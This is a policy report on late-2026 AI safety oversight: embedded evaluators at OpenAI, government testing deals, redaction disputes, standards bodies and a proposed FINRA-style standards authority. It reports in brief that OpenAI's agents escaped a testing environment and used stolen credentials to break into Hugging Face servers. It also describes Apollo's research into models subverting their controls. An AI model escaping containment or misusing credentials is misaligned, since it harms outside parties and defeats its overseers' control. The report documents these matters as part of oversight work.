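In September 2026 Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, each promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that responded by setting conditions for such evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations.

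METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training where a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of the company's staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether their reasoning would reveal such attempts.

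Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for this kind of testing. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's private safety tests, and many records of earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it can report which of its requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

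Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees but still welcomes the programme, because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

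OpenAI has a reasonable case for limiting access at first. Every additional person who can read its code and training records could leak them, and a first pilot is a sensible time to find out which access the evaluators need. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Whether OpenAI later grants the requests it declines this winter will be better evidence of its intentions than the terms of a six-week pilot.

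### Agreements with government testers

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Under these agreements, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release, and would suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that it can measure abilities that matter to national security.

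The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that include work with the UK AI Security Institute and, like the American agreements, are voluntary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had worked with both government institutes and with private evaluators on testing before release. Outside assessors received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. Access to the final candidate matters because further training can change a model after an earlier version has been tested. In its account of external testing, OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4.

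Government testers can use classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, which most private evaluators can't. They also don't depend on developers for funding. But elected governments set their priorities, and they concentrate on security, so their tests are of little help to a hospital. A government may also have good reasons not to publish what it finds about weapons, in which case buyers have to trust that the developer fixed the problem.

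### Who pays, who publishes and who can end access

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to publish unfavorable findings. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and desks. Even without a fee, an evaluator that annoys a developer might not get access next time. The prospect of future business can also create pressure. Mowshowitz says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and notes a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence.

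Control over publication can matter more than money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, because publishing a competitor's research methods could make a race more dangerous.

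METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This lets readers see where the gaps are, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

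Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These two reasons can be hard to separate in practice, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding about training will usually contain confidential details of the training. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management can compare them with the redacted version.

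*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. If an assessor finds a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it at once would help attackers. But a delay could also let the company release a product before buyers hear about the problem. An agreement should therefore set a deadline after which the assessor can publish a general warning, even if the details stay secret.

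In all these arrangements, the developer can eventually end access. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but it has announced no right to keep its access if they decide against it. Transluce plans to describe the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If every evaluator did this, readers could at least compare how much freedom each developer allowed.

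### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside evaluators also depend on the developer's employees to explain what the evaluators are looking at. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

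OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. Chan (2026) quotes the company's statement in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the dismissals followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. Forlini (2026) notes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company did not disclose the specific reasons for the dismissals or link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

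The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI told Wang it dismissed her over her access to an executive's email. She says she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

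In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking a story about the company's models to The Information. They write that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time. They also say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

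Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the policies and the messages. A company can dismiss people for mishandling secrets even if they work on safety, and employees can break an unclear rule in good faith. Whichever account is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, because OpenAI hasn't explained publicly what the three did wrong.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not done so by November, when it chose METR as one of four evaluators. The researchers had also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and Apollo's agreement now includes such a rule. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,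 Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. A written rule may make it easier for employees to talk, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which of their statements Apollo can publish.

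## The organisations in which competitors write standards together

Apollo's rule about what it may publish from talks with employees binds only Apollo and OpenAI. Another evaluator that wanted the same rule would have to negotiate it with each developer, unless it became a standard. Competing developers already meet in several organisations that could write such a standard. These organisations differ in who writes the text, how members settle disagreements, and whether anyone checks that companies follow the standard.

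### From a practice to a standard

Suppose Developer A counts the best of three attempts at each question in its medication test, while Developer B allows only one. The hospital would like every test report to state the number of attempts.

B might start the process by proposing a standard to an organisation that both developers belong to. A working group then drafts the wording and settles unclear cases, such as whether an answer that the software cut off halfway counts as an attempt. The members then decide whether to adopt the draft. If they need consensus, A can refuse to agree until the draft suits it. If a majority is enough, the other members can outvote A, but A can then ignore the standard if it is voluntary.

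In the formal standard that the organisation publishes, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If developers "should" report the number of attempts, A can leave it out and still claim to follow the standard. An assessor can fail A's report for that omission only if the standard uses "shall". In the conformity assessment, the assessor would compare the reported number with the test logs.

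The last step is adoption. The hospital could reject bids that don't meet the standard, an insurer could charge more to cover products that don't meet it, or a legislature could make it compulsory. The American boiler code gained legal force when states and cities adopted a text that volunteer engineers had written.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum works mainly on the early steps. Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024, and it still had six members in June 2026. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. According to the Longterm Wiki's summary of the Forum's membership page, members must also commit for at least three years and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend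 a release.

The first criterion excludes hospitals, assessors and most researchers from membership, although the Forum consults outside experts. Each member company has one executive on the board. Nvidia and SpaceX signed the September accord with the White House but don't belong to the Forum. No European or Chinese developer belongs to it either.

The Forum has four workstreams: biology, cyberattacks, the security of AI systems themselves, and the frameworks companies use to manage severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports up to September 2026. One brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those developers should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. Another describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for more assessment or stronger safeguards.

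Eight of the 18 titles contain the word "preliminary", "emerging" or "early". That caution is reasonable in a young field, and an agreed vocabulary makes later standards easier to write. But the briefs are only advice, so members can disregard them without breaking any rule. The Forum's executive director also told a House subcommittee that it has a policy against lobbying (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). It comments on drafts from government bodies such as NIST, and leaves it to others to make its practices compulsory.

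The Forum is small, with revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. It also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme funded by its founding members and several philanthropists. One of the fund's grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. Testers can run it on any developer's model, but the Forum's description of the test doesn't specify a score at which a developer would have to act.

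### What the Forum's members tell each other

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from May 2026, explains how the agreement works. Companies that receive information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents.

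Suppose Developer A discovers that disguising a request in a particular way gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. A can describe the method to Developer B so that B can test it on its own model and block it. B may not use the information for marketing. Mistakes that A's model makes about warfarin would probably fall outside the agreement, which targets the most serious risks that are distinctive to frontier models.

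The Frontier Model Forum reports that shared information led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year, but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how much the agreement has achieved. It plans to admit other developers and is exploring how to share information with governments.

The Forum also argues that voluntary reporting works better than compulsory reporting for near misses. If telling a competitor about a problem could trigger a legal duty to report it, companies would tell each other less. The airlines' confidential pooling of reports supports this, although the unused records of close encounters between aircraft near Washington show that shared reports help only if somebody acts on them.

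### The Appia Foundation

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software and technical standards, launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to work on the later steps. Appia's purpose is to turn general standards into criteria that an assessor can check. It began with 13 members:

| Role | Members |
|---|---|
| Provide models, platforms or chips | Arm, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |
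| Use AI in their own products and services | Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric, Siemens |
| Assess AI systems or help companies comply | Naaia, Nemko |
| Insure AI systems | Armilla AI |

Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were not among them. But Appia's members include companies that buy AI as well as companies that sell it, which the Forum's membership doesn't guarantee. A buyer like Siemens has reason to want reliable evidence. Assessors have a commercial interest too, because they can sell more assessments if the specifications require more checking. Nemko Digital, part of the certification company Nemko, describes early membership as a chance to shape the criteria "while they are still taking form". Members write the specifications, while academics, governments and civil society are to have an advisory board.

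The specifications will have two layers. The first, Requirements and Guidance, covers what a system or company has to do. The second, Assessment Enablement, covers how to evaluate whether it has done so. For the hospital's problem, a requirement might be that developers report the number of attempts, and the matching assessment text might list which logs to examine and how many questions to sample.

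Appia also wants customers to be able to reuse their suppliers' evidence. In an invented example, 40 software companies build health assistants on Developer A's model. Assessing the model costs $50,000, and assessing each assistant's own parts costs $10,000. If every software company pays for both, the total is 40 × $60,000 = $2.4 million. If Developer A has its model assessed once and all 40 rely on the result, the total is $50,000 + 40 × $10,000 = $450,000.

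The saving depends on whether the evidence still applies to the finished product. Developer A might show that its model warns about ibuprofen when a patient mentioned warfarin twenty messages earlier. If a software company deletes old messages to save money, its assistant won't give the warning, even though the evidence about the model is correct. Under Appia's plan, each company remains accountable for its own part, so the software company would have to test what happens when it deletes messages. Developer A would need to state the conditions under which it obtained the evidence, or the software company might not know it needed this test. A mistake in the original assessment would also affect all 40 assistants.

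Appia's members are still drafting the specifications, and its steering committee hasn't decided whether Appia will run its own assessment schemes. The Appia Foundation describes conformity as "a technical result, not a legal status", so a regulator can still find an assessed system unlawful. Insurers may act sooner than regulators. Armilla AI's chief executive said at the launch that shared criteria would let insurers price AI risk. Insurers could then charge more to cover systems without evidence of conformity.

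### The international and European committees

Companies have no votes in the formal standards committees. The members of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint international committee on AI, are countries, each represented by its national standards body. Employees of Google or OpenAI can join national delegations as experts. At the main vote, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. No developer can block a standard alone, but a large one can afford to send experts through several delegations, which is usually too expensive for a hospital.

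SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It contains requirements, so a company can fail an audit against it. Auditors check whether the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The hospital would learn from such a certificate that a developer has a procedure for dealing with complaints about bad medical advice, but not how often its model gives such advice. The committee's impact assessment standard, ISO/IEC 42005, offers only guidance, so a developer can't fail it.

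CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is the equivalent committee of the European standards organisations. National standards bodies vote there too, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. Its main task is to write the standards that will accompany the European Union's AI Act. One of its documents, the technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, reviews existing ways of assessing AI systems and the difficulties AI creates for them, but does not set a threshold for passing.

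### How laws create demand for standards

The AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy. The law doesn't define "appropriate" accuracy for every product, and harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) explains that a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in another way, but that takes more work and carries more legal risk, so most companies will want to follow the standard.

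The European Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of the end of April 2025, which the committees missed. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the standards weren't ready. A law can create demand for a standard and then be delayed because the standard isn't ready, which gives companies that dislike the law a reason to draft slowly. The delay also has an innocent explanation, since the committees had to get many countries to agree on a subject with little settled practice.

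The Act has rules for general-purpose models that are separate from its high-risk duties, which don't apply to a frontier model merely because it is powerful. The general-purpose rules took effect in August 2025. Until harmonised standards exist for them, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The last phrase could give the Forum's briefs some legal importance, because a developer may have to explain what it does with advice it helped to write.

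*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that this approach suits a field where rules written early may soon be wrong but waiting may leave people unprotected. Companies design and disclose their own practices, government bodies check their claims, and legislators can use the evidence to write better rules. The approach depends heavily on these checks, because a company can easily keep its promises if it promises little in its framework. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for the largest companies. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

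### The Paris Call

Governments can also ask for common standards without passing a law. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards. Signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. If they kept these promises, the hospital could look up two developers' results in one place and in the same form.

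The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Hugging Face, Domyn, Cohere and Black Forest Labs). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The texts also differ slightly. The Dutch text and the host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text doesn't.

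The United States and China did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc reported that Google and Meta did not sign either. A common format that leaves out Google would be of limited use to a hospital comparing the leading models.

The declaration leaves most of the steps towards a standard to others. It recognises that NAAIMES, the network of government institutes, can help to make results comparable, but gives no organisation the job of writing the format. It sets no deadline, no shared limit on risk and no penalty. Developers are to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves room for disagreement about when that is. The signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but this has no effect on frontier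 models where an authority has no such standard for them.

Declarations like this can still be useful. Officials can cite them when they request work from a standards committee, and a company that later refuses to use the common format would have to explain why. A fair test of the Paris Call will be whether anyone starts drafting that format in 2027.

### Whether standards can keep up with models

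Critics often complain that formal standards take years while models change in months. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release nine in that time. By then, a committee's test questions might have leaked into training data, or become so easy that every model answers them correctly.

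Defenders reply that standards for processes and reporting go out of date more slowly than test items. In the British cyber-range tests, for example, a standard that fixed the budget at 10 million tokens would have missed the improvement at 100 million, while one that only required testers to report the budget would have worked for either budget.

This reply is mostly right, but reporting standards also go out of date. A list written in 2022 for chatbots that answered one question at a time might not have mentioned tools, or signs that a model recognised the test, and either can now change a result. Some process standards also last a long time because they require so little. A requirement to do "appropriate testing" may never go out of date, but two developers could meet it with tests of very different quality.

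One solution is to divide the work. A formal standard could require developers to run a current medication test and report the number of attempts and the margin of error. A smaller organisation could then replace the questions every few months without another committee vote. Developers would have less warning of what their models must pass, and whoever chose the questions would have considerable power over those developers. The standard would therefore also need rules about who chooses the questions and how a developer can object.

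Rivals can move much faster on shared software formats than on safety standards. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) grew from three projects to ten in its first year, and in October it accepted contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the Chinese company Alibaba. Usually one company had already built something before offering it to the others, who could test whether it worked. A group writing a safety standard has to agree on what counts as safe, which it can't settle by trying out a draft.

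### What a developer can fail

A developer can fail a standard only if the standard contains requirements and someone can report that the developer didn't meet them. Few of the organisations have both. Other industry groups are also writing guidance for auditors. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describes how to check whether a developer has implemented specified controls.

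| Organisation | Who decides | What it has produced | What a developer can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six developers | Briefs, reports and an agreement to share information | Nothing, though a company can be refused membership |
| Appia Foundation | Member companies | Specifications in draft | Nothing yet |
| SC 42 | Countries | ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance such as ISO/IEC 42005 | An audit of how it manages AI, under 42001 |
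| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European countries | A review of assessment methods, with standards for the AI Act in progress | Nothing under the review |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An industry association | Guidelines for auditors | A check of its controls |
| MLCommons | A working group open to anyone | The AILuminate benchmark | A graded test of its model's answers |

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might add to this list, but it hadn't launched by early December 2026. The testing agreements with American and British government institutes are voluntary and set no public pass mark.

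Most of the checks that a developer can fail today assess the company rather than its models, partly because management practices change slowly enough for a committee to describe, and partly because companies can accept an audit of their procedures without being ranked against a rival. These audits are still useful because a developer that keeps no record of complaints is unlikely to notice that its model is harming patients. A hospital that wanted evidence about both the company and the model could ask each bidder for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AILuminate grade, but neither would show whether the model's advice about warfarin is correct.

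## The plan for an industry-run standards authority

AI developers now write standards together in several organisations, but none of these can keep an unsafe model off the market. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that could eventually do so. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning to start a similar body themselves, but without the government supervision that would have given it legal power.

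### Hassabis's proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis called for a Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms under federal supervision. The AI industry would pay most of the new body's costs, because frontier testing needs scarce specialists and a great deal of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

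The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above its thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The developer would share that model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. They would replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model on them.

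Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States. Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were reliable enough, so a developer that feared the compulsory stage could delay it by repeatedly finding fault with the tests. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers, though competition law might prevent this.

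Thirty days is short for this kind of work. Apollo Research's pilot inside OpenAI is planned to last four months, and it covers only a few questions about one company's models. A review just before release would also miss dangers that arise while a developer uses a model internally.

Many of Google's rivals welcomed the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei had suggested a similar idea a month earlier, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release and a body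 that could limit access to systems it judged too dangerous.

The companies also had a commercial reason to want a regulator. In June, Anthropic had temporarily disabled two of its models because of US export controls, and OpenAI had significantly changed a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered the government's actions excessive. A regulator with published tests would at least be more predictable.

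### How the government's part fell away

Days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints the report, notes that it was still unclear which tests the plan would require, who would pay for the regulator and what the SEC's role would be.

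The plan then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. According to 李, the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

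OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, which made common standards seem more urgent. A review before release would not necessarily have prevented the break-in, because it happened during a test.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported on 13 September that the three companies had been in talks before Amodei's essay of 12 September. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, but it did not announce a name, a date or a set of powers. The Information reported those details on 24 September, citing unnamed people. It said the companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027.

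As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a charter or any appointments, nor do they appear to have abandoned the plan. The description below of the authority's functions is therefore more than two months old, and any of it may have changed.

### What the authority would do

According to 李, the working group envisions an authority that would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors.

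The work on voluntary promises may be the most useful, because developers have made so many vague ones. For example, the authority could turn the promise of "honest" models in the Dumfries House Principles into a named test with published results.

Certifying auditors would fill a gap in the September accord between the White House and six developers. The accord's published terms give no common test of an auditor's competence. Each company is to hire its own auditor by 31 December, although Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote President Trump as saying that the companies are "really going to be policing each other". If the authority opens in early 2027, it will have to decide whether to approve auditors who have already started work.

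The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI already tests some frontier models for the government, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add more tests. CAISI had also lost its director in July, after only about three months. OpenAI had called in June for a stronger CAISI, so it presumably doesn't see an industry body as a complete replacement.

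If CAISI and the authority tested the same model, they would need a common harness and scoring method. Otherwise they might publish different results, as the American, British and Singaporean institutes did when they tested the same Llama model. It would be sensible for CAISI to handle tests about weapons, where classified knowledge helps, and for the authority to handle the rules for reporting and auditing, which don't depend on it.

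The group also had to decide which models count as frontier models. Hassabis's benchmarks could be used to decide this, but he wants the body to update the thresholds as AI improves, which could exempt dangerous models. If the threshold rose from 80 points this year to 90 next year, a model that scores 85 would no longer need a review, although it would be just as able to help someone attack a power station. A threshold tied to a particular dangerous ability would avoid this problem, as long as it stayed in place until defences against that ability improved.

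### How FINRA makes firms comply

FINRA is a not-for-profit organisation that writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. American law requires almost every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join, so a firm can't escape the rules by resigning, and expulsion normally puts it out of that business.

The SEC supervises FINRA. When FINRA's board approves a new rule, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and can reject it. A firm that FINRA penalizes can appeal to the SEC. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 people, made up of the chief executive, ten members from the industry, and 11 to 14 from the public.

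| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms | Voluntary at first, with a compulsory test later | No legal duty to join |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC reviews them | The body writes them under federal oversight | The authority writes them without government oversight |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Eventually, no US release without a pass | Not set out |
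| Board | Public majority | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not set out |
| Money | Mostly from the industry | Mostly from the industry | Not set out |

The authority would therefore share FINRA's industry origins but lack its legal powers. It could still write penalties into a membership contract. Suppose thorough testing costs Developer B $40 million, mostly in lost sales from a later release, and the authority catches half the members that skip it. To deter B, the fine would have to exceed $80 million, since B would have only a 50 per cent chance of paying it. B might resign instead of paying and keep selling its model.

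Expulsion would work better if hospitals and insurers favoured members. Supporters can also argue that legislators could later adopt the rules a voluntary body develops, as American states did with the boiler code. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Kahn quotes, said he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory ones, along with independent audits. The reported plan includes auditors but no roadmap to mandatory rules.

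Giving the authority legal power could raise constitutional problems, because American courts generally require a government agency to supervise a private body that enforces federal law. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier on whether a similar body for AI would be constitutional. Frazier argues that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of highly capable models, which is also the main reason for wanting industry expertise. A purely private authority would largely avoid the constitutional question because it would not exercise government power.

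FINRA hasn't always been strict, despite its powers. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, says its fines are too low and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on lawsuits against brokers, studied FINRA's power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, though SLCG identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from such findings, but it based them on public records of complaints and regulatory action.

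### Would the founders control it?

An industry captures a regulator when the regulator comes to serve the industry instead of the public. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called Hassabis's proposal a "self-serving roadmap". Nader Henein of the research company Gartner said that self-regulation would inevitably produce conflicts of interest. Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute about the lessons of financial regulation, argues that self-regulatory bodies should have a narrow role and can't replace public oversight.

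FINRA's history supports this worry. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that Nasdaq's dealers had unduly influenced the association. The SEC ordered 14 changes, including substantial public representation in the association's governance.

FINRA now wants to reverse part of that settlement. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board with an industry majority of one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement Action* (2026). The smallest permitted board would have seven industry members and five public members. FINRA argues that the old conflicts ended when it sold Nasdaq, that its professional staff control enforcement decisions, and that the change would bring in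 more industry expertise. It would keep a public majority on its audit committee. These are reasonable arguments, but FINRA can make them only because the SEC would still supervise it. The AI authority would have no supervisor that could approve or reject such a change.

The AI authority's founders could also write a biased safety rule that they sincerely believe is neutral. Suppose the authority requires every developer to monitor conversations for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because they run their models on computers they control or rent. An open-weight developer can't monitor a model that a hospital has downloaded and runs on its own computers, an arrangement the hospital may have chosen to protect its patients' privacy.

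Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times also quotes him as agreeing that AI needs guardrails but objecting to who writes them. Cohere's staff helped write AILuminate in a working group open to anyone, so the company has accepted common tests when it could help design them.

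Supporters reply that the leading developers understand frontier models best and can afford to test them properly. This is a good reason to ask them for advice and money, but not to let them decide alone which results count as a pass. The authority could, without the government's permission, publish its draft rules, give outsiders time to object and explain why it rejected any objections.

### Smaller developers, Meta and China

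Rules with a fixed cost burden small companies most. If preparing a model for review costs $5 million, a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05 per cent of it on each review, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 5 per cent. Hassabis would address this by exempting models below the frontier, including those from most start-ups and universities. The exemption protects a small developer until it builds a model that can compete with the founders' models, when it would have to pay for the same review with far less money. The authority could charge in proportion to revenue, so that the cost of a review did not keep small developers from competing.

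Hassabis expects developers to work with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities, but this would be harder for open-weight developers after release. OpenAI can change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, whereas an open-weight developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. This may justify stricter testing before release. It is also a reason to include open-weight developers when the authority writes its tests.

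李 reports that the founders did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-model developers, though the authority's standards could cover them later if their models passed the threshold. Developers left out of the first round would avoid the early costs, but the founders would set the rules that those developers later had to follow.

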